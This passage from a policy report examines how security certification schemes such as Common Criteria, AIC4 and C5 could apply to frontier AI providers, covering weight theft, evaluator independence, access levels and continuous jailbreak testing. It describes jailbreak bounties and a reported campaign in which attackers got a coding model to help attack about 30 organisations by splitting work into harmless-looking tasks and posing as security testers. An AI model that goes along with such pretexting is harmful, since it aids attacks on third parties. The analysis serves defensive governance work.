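The annual cycle also leaves gaps. ETSI's specification for continuous assessment, TS 104 008, would fill some of them by starting a new round of checks whenever the provider updates a model or its data drifts. Outside auditors could use the reports, according to Help Net Security. These checks work for anything software can measure, such as an error rate on a fixed test set, but they wouldn't replace a person who tries to invent a new attack.

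Some audit firms present AIC4 as a way to prepare for the AI Act. KPMG, for example, writes that providers can use it to demonstrate security, robustness and governance in line with the Act. An AIC4 audit report can serve as evidence, but it creates no presumption of conformity under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, because AIC4 is not a certification scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act.

Providers will soon have another way to get an AI system certified in Germany. The TÜV testing organisations plan to start a joint AI certification programme in 2027, as ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports. For one of the programme's three certificates, they assess the risks of a system in its actual use and check how the provider limits them, both in documents and on site. This would give customers a judgement on a particular use, which BSI currently leaves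 them to make themselves.

### General-purpose models and stolen weights

BSI wrote AIC4 for methods such as random forests and deep neural networks, with image classification and language processing as typical uses. A large language model is a deep neural network, so the catalogue can apply to it. However, BSI says that the catalogue does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and that the criteria would need to be adapted for it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train chat models, including to refuse harmful requests.

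A more serious mismatch is that AIC4 relies on customers to decide whether a service is secure enough for their own purposes. This makes sense for a hospital choosing an image classifier, but it works badly for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, because the people at risk are not customers and will never see the report. A company that uses the invented model to summarise invoices has little reason to care how well the classifiers block questions about nerve agents.

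The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written newer audit guidelines specifically for model providers. The auditor's first task is to confirm that the provider has policies for model assurance and tracks their versions. An auditor can check this easily, but like SR-02, it concerns the provider's procedures and does not measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

C5 is more useful than AIC4 for preventing weight theft, because protecting the weight file depends on access control, encryption and monitoring, which are ordinary cloud security measures that C5 covers. The new C5 criteria on confidential computing could also help protect decrypted weights on inference servers. AIC4 does, however, require providers to consider attacks that extract data from a model.

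An attestation could cover much that is only an assumption in the certificate for the invented weight store. Auditors could examine staff accounts, backups and access to the training cluster over a whole year, but the developer would have to include all of these in its description, and a reader should check that it did. C5 is written mainly for customers worried about their own data, but the weights belong to the developer.

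The developer could therefore use both a certificate, to show that a laboratory had attacked the key-release software, and a type 2 report, to show that staff followed the rules around it. Even then, an auditor who samples the recorded exports of a checkpoint cannot find an unrecorded copy.

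## Choosing the evaluator and limiting conflicts of interest

The hypothetical developer chooses and pays both the auditor who samples its records and the laboratory that attacks its key-release software, and it can replace either one next year. Its customers rely on both verdicts but have no say in the contracts.

### What happens when the vendor pays

Security economists blame many of certification's failures on the vendor choosing and paying the laboratory. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria made this case in *Certification and Evaluation* (2009). In Patel's summary of the economists' view, the arrangement leads to a market for lemons. The term comes from the economics of used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

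Two licensed laboratories might bid to evaluate the invented weight store. One asks for $400,000 and nine months and is known for finding flaws. The other asks for $250,000 and five months and rarely fails anyone. If the store passes, the certificate will look the same either way, so customers have no reason to pay more for the stricter test. A developer that only wants the certificate will hire the lenient laboratory, and the strict one must relax its standards or lose business.

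Vendor payment is a bigger problem for evaluating safeguards than for evaluating weight protection, because a missed flaw harms different people. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses its own investment, so it has a reason to want a strict test of the system that stores them. A failed safeguard mostly harms other people, and an honest report of the flaw could delay a launch. Laboratories do have licences and reputations to protect, but an annoyed client can leave immediately, while a missed flaw may stay hidden for years, as EUCLEAK did.

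A weak evaluation can miss flaws in how protections fit together, even when each one is sound, as the PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a paperclip shows. Its tamper sensors mostly worked, but card data and the PIN travelled unencrypted along a line that an attacker could reach without triggering the sensors. Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson discuss such failures in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012).

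The evaluation report was secret, so outsiders couldn't learn whether the laboratory had considered that line. The payment industry had approved the device, and the British banks' trade body called it "Common Criteria evaluated", but the British scheme had not certified it. A buyer can avoid being misled this way by checking for the product on the scheme's public list.

### How paperwork displaces testing

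A scheme's reviewers mostly judge a laboratory by its report, so the laboratory has to produce a complete record as well as a correct verdict. According to Patel, the record needs a packet capture and screenshots for each test, tied to the exact test, build and configuration. An evaluation can include hundreds of tests, and evaluators often work on several devices at once.

Suppose a laboratory has budgeted 1,000 hours for 400 tests, and documenting each test takes an hour and a half. That leaves 400 hours to run the tests and look for new attacks. If the vendor changes the build halfway through, weeks of captures may become useless. The laboratory can't drop any required tests, so it will probably recover the time by searching less thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

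The vendor's documents also take time. A functional specification should describe each security interface precisely enough to check, but Patel finds that some vendors assemble theirs from datasheets, which explain what the product is for. The laboratory then sends the document back, sometimes repeatedly. Cryptography causes similar delays because the American scheme requires separate validation certificates for many algorithms. A vendor may discover that its certificate covers a different processor or an older version of the library, and testing can't make up for the missing certificate.

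Auditors have even more reason to check paperwork instead of testing when safeguards are learned. They can confirm in minutes that a manager signed a classifier review, as in an AIC4 audit, but might spend weeks looking for a jailbreak. A report could describe either as an assessment of robustness.

Schemes can't abolish the records, because reviewers need them to catch a laboratory that skipped its tests. Schemes could instead reserve a minimum number of hours for attacks and have reviewers repeat a random sample of tests.

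### Licensing, oversight and published targets

Schemes already limit conflicts of interest, partly by licensing laboratories. An American laboratory needs both accreditation from a national programme and the scheme's approval. Under the EUCC regulation, a laboratory or certification body that works at the "high" level also needs authorisation from a national authority, and the certification bodies at that level assess one another.

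Someone who doesn't depend on the vendor's fee can make the final decision. In France, a 2002 decree gives that job to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which writes the certification reports, may add any warning it considers useful for security, and issues the certificates (ANSSI, 2026). Private certification bodies need closer supervision. ICCC's 2026 programme lists one such body at SGS Brightsight, the company whose laboratory evaluated MindSpore. A company that both tests and certifies has to keep its testing and certification teams separate, or the certification team's review adds little.

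Pressure for faster certification could make laboratories harder to supervise. Viou (2026), who works for the security vendor Fortinet, writes in *EUCC* that the European Commission's proposed replacement for the Cybersecurity Act is meant to accelerate and industrialise certification. If schemes start to compare laboratories by speed, they will also need to check which ones miss flaws.

Published security targets let outsiders see when a vendor has drawn a narrow boundary. The American scheme, NIAP, also restricts what a profile may leave out. In February 2025 it updated its acceptance policy to require that every profile include a product's core functionality, which it defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed" (atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*). A chat service's primary purpose is to answer requests, so a profile that covered only staff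 login and audit logs would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

These measures do more to control the laboratory's procedure than its effort. The technical report stays confidential, so a buyer still can't tell whether the evaluators tried hard.

### Three candidates for the invented developer

The developer could turn to a state security agency, a commercial laboratory that a scheme has licensed, or a specialist AI auditor.

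| | State security agency | Licensed laboratory | Specialist AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Depends on law or voluntary agreements, and may include unreleased models | The contract covers design documents, test builds and, at higher levels, source code | Often only the ability to send requests, for a few days |
| Competence | Knows how foreign states attack, but has few staff to spare | Strong on cryptography, hardware and sites, with little experience of language models | Strong on jailbreaks and model behaviour, usually weaker on hardware and sites |
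| Secrecy | Can handle classified information, but may publish very little | Keeps the technical report confidential, while the scheme publishes the security target | Works under confidentiality agreements, often for competing developers |
| Independence | Doesn't need the developer's money, but has political goals | The scheme reviews its work, but the developer can replace it | May depend on a few developers for both income and access |
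| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | The developer, donors or a government |

State agencies have interests of their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, is also supposed to support the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). An agency with an intelligence mission might prefer to exploit a weakness it found rather than report it.

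Evaluator capacity is another limit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI, the British institute, assessed 30 models in two years. If three companies each released a model every eight weeks, they would produce about 20 a year, more than AISI's average of 15.

The field of specialist AI evaluators is young. Hurel and colleagues list Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly pursue their own goals; METR, which measures what tasks models can carry out; and Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity. No certification scheme reviews their reports the way it would review a laboratory's.

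### How much access an evaluator needs

Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels of access so that evaluators and developers can at least describe what they have agreed:

- **AL1:** the evaluator sends requests and sees the answers, with minimal information about the model. This might suit a minor update.
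- **AL2:** the evaluator also gets limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and substantial documentation. This might suit a large jump in capability.
- **AL3:** the evaluator can examine all the internals, retrain the model and read comprehensive documentation. This might suit a release that depends on the result.

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European code of practice, but the code doesn't define them. Their proposal concerns tests of dangerous capabilities, so a laboratory attacking a weight store would need different access, such as administrator accounts and spare hardware.

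*Frontier AI Auditing*, another 2026 proposal, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI assurance levels that grade the confidence an audit can provide. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should still work if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Neither proposal is a rule, and neither scale corresponds to the Common Criteria assurance levels.

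Giving evaluators more access creates more ways to lose the weights. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops with evaluators, security specialists and frontier developers, identify seven risks, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. Google, whose models outsiders evaluate, helped fund their framework for giving evaluators access. The risks are still real. For example, an evaluator can sometimes infer a model's size and design from its token probabilities, and one who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another.

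The hypothetical developer could keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators temporary accounts to run approved tools through a controlled interface. This would protect the weights but reveal the tests to the developer. A separate server that neither side could inspect alone would protect both the weights and the tests, though Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations.

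Time is harder to find. An evaluation of 20 working days, which is long by current standards, would take half of the developer's eight-week release cycle.

### What governments have proposed and enacted

France has the most developed proposal for applying Common Criteria to AI. ANSSI started a working group in 2025 with French licensed laboratories and other organisations, according to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026). The group has produced generic methods based on Common Criteria, with some extensions, and wants international approval for them. The methods aren't tied to particular uses or evaluation levels, so someone would still have to decide how strong a given product must be.

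An ANSSI official and a manager from the laboratory Serma described the proposal in a conference talk, and it isn't binding. Laboratories know which tests are practical, but they also sell evaluations, so they shouldn't decide alone how much testing is enough. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* gives the agency's general position that AI systems have specific vulnerabilities and that security doctrine must adapt to them.

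Officials at ACN, the Italian cybersecurity agency, have so far offered analysis but no method. One argues in ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) that certification should evolve without AI replacing its existing roles. Two others warn in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) that manufacturers now use AI to build products too complex for human evaluators to analyse with the resources of a standard evaluation.

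Laboratories could respond by using AI themselves. A panel led by the head of the Italian certification body was due to discuss the risks, including unreliable analysis and evaluators losing their skills (ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*). A laboratory would also have a conflict of interest if it used the invented developer's model to search that developer's code for flaws, because its evaluation would rely partly on its client's product.

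The American scheme has been less specific. In the abstract for its conference talk, it promises five priorities for the coming year but doesn't mention AI (ICCC's *US Scheme Update* (2026)), though it may still be working on AI. ISO's project to extend Common Criteria to AI is still a draft, as is ISO/IEC 25959, the planned standard on attack potential. ISO describes the project as a set of notes on how evaluators should apply existing assurance requirements and work steps to AI, and it is also considering a new class of functional requirements.

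The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The requirements reach developers through their contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the armed forces doesn't have to meet them.

A June 2026 executive order created a different kind of review, in which agencies test models with advanced cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* describes the framework as complete but unpublished, and adds that it reportedly excludes open models. The order is in force, but it makes participation voluntary and explicitly does not create a licensing system.

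The review measures what a model can do to other people's computers, so a good result would not show that the model's own weights are secure. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because it could help attackers, but customers won't know which tests a model took or what counted as passing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, but customers and smaller developers apparently didn't get that chance. In August, five Democratic senators called for a public framework and asked the administration to explain whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. They wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. A public framework with a secret benchmark would resemble Common Criteria, which also keeps the details of attacks confidential.

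### Lessons from seven American regimes

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that a successful regime needs a capable lead organisation, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. If one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps remain.

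Licensing laboratories mainly strengthens verification. It does little if the requirements are vague or if a developer that fails can carry on as before. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches for frontier AI:

| Approach | Who checks | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Inspectors, auditors and independent government penetration testers | High | High | Heavy |
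| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | A third-party assessor, before the government authorises the developer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | A third-party auditor, with review by a committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | No required check | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting results. The mandatory approach also protects whistleblowers, who can report a skipped test that left no trace in the records. The researchers favour stricter, government-led regimes if policymakers expect frontier AI to cause catastrophic harm, and lighter ones if they don't.

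Illinois's audit duty for developers and California's registry of auditors both address this problem, but neither by itself changes who pays the auditor. The duty ensures that an audit happens, but if developers can choose any auditor, the lemons argument implies that many will choose a lenient one. The registry helps buyers see who the auditors are, and can deter bad work if the state removes auditors who do it.

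### Dividing the work

No single evaluator suits all of the hypothetical developer's system. A licensed laboratory is the best choice for the weight store, because the tests are conventional and the developer has its own reasons to want them done well. Specialist auditors should attack the safeguards. A state agency could advise on foreign attackers and test the most dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't have the staff to examine every release.

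The developer can still pay for the evaluation without controlling the result. It could pay a fee into a fund run by the scheme, and the scheme would assign the evaluator. Until a scheme offers this, the contract can set a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, reserve a minimum number of hours for attacks, and bar the evaluator from selling the developer advice on how to pass. The ban on selling advice would have ruled out the arrangement for MindSpore, in which the laboratory helped set the security objectives it then evaluated.

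The evaluator also needs the right to disclose that an evaluation took place, even if the developer ends it early. Without that right, the developer could dismiss three auditors who found jailbreaks and publish only the report of a fourth who found none.

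## Keeping the verdict valid as the system changes

An evaluation describes a system as it was during the tests. Suppose the invented developer submits its inference service for a twelve-month evaluation on 1 January. By the following January it has released six newer models and updated its classifiers 52 times, so no customer can use the version the laboratory examined.

Buyers of ordinary products face a milder form of this problem. Patel points out that when a vendor publishes a security patch, the owner of a certified firewall can either install it and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Customers of the invented service don't get that choice, because the developer updates it for everyone at once.

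Certification bodies have several remedies for slow cycles. Most of them work better for the developer's weight store than for its classifiers.

### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

The oldest remedy is assurance continuity. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, describes it as a way to extend a certificate to an updated version without a completely new certification. The vendor writes an impact analysis report on what it changed and how each change affects security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate through maintenance. A major change requires re-evaluation, in which a laboratory examines the new version but reuses earlier results that still apply. *Assurance Continuity* from IPA, the agency that runs the Japanese scheme, also covers re-assessment of an unchanged product when attacks have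 changed.

CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) makes these processes a minimum for members of the international recognition arrangement, who may add their own requirements. The first version, CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2004), assumed that certification bodies could trust the developer's evidence. Under that version, developers could send an impact report only to the body that had overseen the original evaluation. This restriction stops developers from seeking a more lenient reviewer, but it also prevents them from leaving a slow one.

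The hypothetical developer would have to write 52 impact reports a year for its classifiers alone. Even at two days each, reviewing them would take a reviewer 104 working days.

The reviewer would also have to decide which updates are minor. Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) gives smartcard makers practical examples of minor and major changes. A scheme would need similar examples for classifiers, and the size of an edit would be a poor guide to whether it is minor. Raising an input classifier's blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes one number, but every jailbreak that scores between the two then gets past that classifier.

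### Evaluating how a product changes

ISO/IEC TS 9569 (2023) extends Common Criteria to patch management. The laboratory evaluates the original product and the vendor's process for changing it. The requirements don't include evaluating or testing the patched product.

Under a draft of the specification, ISO/IEC's *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), the vendor documents how it decides to release a patch, how it tests and signs it, and when support will end. The vendor also writes a security relevance report for every patch, listing the flaws, the changes and their effect on security. During the original evaluation, the evaluator installs a test patch, checks that nobody can bypass patch verification, and reads records to see whether staff follow the process. A vendor with no records yet can do a dry run.

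In one of the draft's examples, a vendor sorts patches into two categories. Its own staff test "internal QA" patches, which include security fixes that leave the design documents unchanged. If a patch changes the security functions and requires new design documents, the vendor starts a re-evaluation immediately.

The method would probably put a retrained classifier in the wrong category, because the classifier's architecture and design documents stay the same. The developer could then treat the update as an internal matter, even though any of the classifier's decisions may have changed. A version of the method for AI would have to sort updates by their effect on behaviour.

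Under the draft, certification bodies that use the method could also review security fixes on a fast track, or accept them by default because the laboratory has already examined the patch process. They could suspend the certificate of a vendor that does not submit a patched product for re-evaluation in time. ICCC's 2026 programme includes a talk by a BSI certifier and a laboratory manager on using the method in practice, so some laboratories already have experience with it.

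The European scheme, set out in the EUCC regulation, adds duties that continue after certification. A certificate holder that learns of a possible vulnerability must record it, analyse its effect on the certified product and, where necessary, propose a remedy. This works well for a flaw in an encryption library, because the vendor can check whether its product contains that library. With jailbreaks, the developer has to test each reported method against the current classifiers, and the result may change the following week.

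Certification bodies can also keep watching products themselves. A Canadian official was due to speak about post-certification monitoring at the same conference.

### Shorter evaluations

Another remedy is to limit the time an evaluation takes. The French agency ANSSI offers a first-level security certification (CSPN) in which evaluators work under a time constraint. ANSSI's *Critères pour l’évaluation en vue d’une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) divides the work into five phases, from reviewing the security target to attacking the product.

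The vendor supplies a security target, a description of the product's cryptography and the manuals. Documents about the development process and an interview with the developers are optional. The evaluators install the product in its typical configuration, test whether its security functions work as described, and try to defeat them. They also check whether the product exposes the computer it runs on to new attacks. The criteria follow EN 17640, a European standard for fixed-time evaluation, and Germany's BSI runs its own fixed-time scheme.

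A time limit makes an evaluation's cost and finishing date more predictable, but the evaluation still can't keep up with weekly updates. Time-limited evaluation would be more useful for a new version of the weight store, which the developer might then leave unchanged for a year.

### Flaws found after certification

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to products after certification. They downloaded the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and compared them with the US National Vulnerability Database. Their program matched a certificate to a product record in the database if the vendor and version agreed and the names were similar enough. The researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

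They found 362 certificates with at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The other 41% were already public, although some vendors may have included a fix that the program couldn't detect.

The 362 certificates are about 7% of the total, but this is not a failure rate. The program found a product record for only 684 certificates, and the database omits many flaws. Smartcard makers seldom report flaws there, so the researchers left smartcards out of most of the analysis. The program also counted flaws anywhere in a product, including in parts outside the evaluation boundary.

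The researchers then tested whether stricter evaluation goes with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The evaluation assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02) and a modest one with their average severity (−0.28). For the grade of vulnerability analysis, the figures were −0.08 and −0.34.

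Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained. Products at higher levels may also be simpler, so stricter evaluation isn't necessarily the cause. Products with stricter requirements for fixing flaws did not have fewer or milder flaws, perhaps because vendors with good procedures also disclose more.

The study also raises doubts about maintenance. The researchers read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a vulnerability had become known since certification. One vendor changed its manual to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the original certification. Several argued that a flaw was outside the evaluation boundary and gave their reasons only in the confidential impact report.

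Certificates seldom seem to be withdrawn because of a vulnerability. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, but only two of those products had a known vulnerability. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a product with a currently listed certificate has no known vulnerabilities.

### Continuous testing at AI developers

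AI developers can also test safeguards in ways that don't depend on a fixed version of the system. A red team, which attacks a system with the developer's permission, can start again after every update. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report.

Anthropic used both on its classifiers. It first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. In February 2025, it put a later version online for a public test. Four participants got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The difference may be due to the new version or to the larger number of attackers. Either way, a certificate for the prototype would have been little help to users of the later version. In 2026, the company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper reported more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer generation and strong protection against universal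 jailbreaks.

Developers usually decide what such programmes cover and what the public learns from them. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology questions. OpenAI wrote the questions, selected the participants, and required them to keep their findings confidential. Britain's AISI has more freedom to publish unwelcome results, such as the universal jailbreaks it has found.

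Live monitoring can find attacks that testers missed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The attackers had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that they were doing security tests. No laboratory could have supplied this evidence before release. However, outsiders have only Anthropic's account, and nobody knows how many similar campaigns it missed.

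| | Product certification | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every requirement in the security target, for one version | Whatever the testers try, on the version running that day |
| Independence | A scheme reviews the laboratory, which the developer pays | The developer usually sets the scope, judges the reports and pays the rewards |
| Comparability | Good if products share a protection profile | Poor, because tasks, rewards and definitions of success differ |
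| Speed | Months to years | Hours to weeks |

Continuous testing suits the classifiers much better because it is fast. It is weakest on independence. If nobody claims a reward for six months, the safeguards may be strong, or the reward may be too small to attract good attackers.

### A certified core and continuously tested safeguards

Patel also considers certifying the process that produces new versions and spot-checking some of them. No scheme has a workable way to do this yet either, but the hypothetical developer's system suggests how it could be combined with certifying a small, stable core.

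The core would contain the weight store, the key-release software, the program that holds each answer until the output classifier approves it, and a loader that installs updates. A licensed laboratory would evaluate all four. The loader would accept a new classifier only if it has a valid signature, two people have approved it, and its test results come from that exact version.

The remaining rules for the loader follow the ISO/IEC draft. The loader installs an update completely or not at all, and keeps the old classifier if the installation fails. It also refuses older versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a classifier with a known jailbreak. If an update blocks far too many requests and the developer needs the old classifier back, staff have to approve and sign the old classifier again as a new release, which leaves a record.

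The classifiers would stay outside the certificate. Before each release, the developer would test them with new requests based on every jailbreak reported so far, and run an automated attack with a fixed amount of computing power. An outside evaluator, assigned by the scheme, would test 13 of the year's 52 updates, choosing them at random after release so that the developer could not prepare for the test. If four of the 52 were seriously flawed, the evaluator would have a 70% chance of picking at least one of them. Customers would already have been using the flawed update, so the spot checks would mainly discourage carelessness.

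The scheme would also need to define which events require more than routine testing. FedRAMP, the American programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, has a category for routine recurring changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes these as regular and often automated, even though they affect security. Replacing every physical firewall to fix a flaw would not count as routine recurring. Weekly classifier updates are regular, so the invented developer's triggers should depend on what an update does rather than how often updates happen. The figures below are illustrative.

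| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A classifier update passes its tests | The developer publishes the version's hash and results |
| An update misses twice as many harmful requests as the last version tested by outsiders | The developer withdraws it, and the evaluator tests its replacement |
| The developer trains a new model | Outside testers attack the safeguards before release, because the same classifiers may protect the new model less well |
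| The developer adds a tool or changes the core | The laboratory re-evaluates the affected part |
| Somebody discloses a flaw in a component of the core, or a new attack on it | The laboratory re-assesses the core within 30 days |

Others besides the developer should be able to trigger these responses. A researcher who reports a jailbreak could copy the report to the certification body, which would then know when the deadline started.

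The trigger for component flaws has to cover software libraries as well as devices. In June 2017, an Austrian company's warning about the ROCA vulnerability listed two products that contained the faulty software. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same library, and the government did not learn that the cards were affected until September. Janovsky and colleagues could link the cards to the warning only by searching from every chip that contained that version of the library.

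This design resolves the slow-cycle objection for the core, which might change once a year. The objection still holds for the classifiers, so nobody certifies them, and the buyer gets a recent test record instead.

### What a buyer could still not infer

A buyer could not tell from the certificate and last week's test results whether the hypothetical service can resist a jailbreak invented today. The buyer also could not assume that an update the evaluator did not select for testing was as good as those it tested.

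A fall in reported jailbreaks would also be ambiguous. Attackers may be finding fewer, or they may be keeping the ones they find secret so they can use or sell them. The developer can't tell which from its monitoring, because that counts only the attacks it detects.
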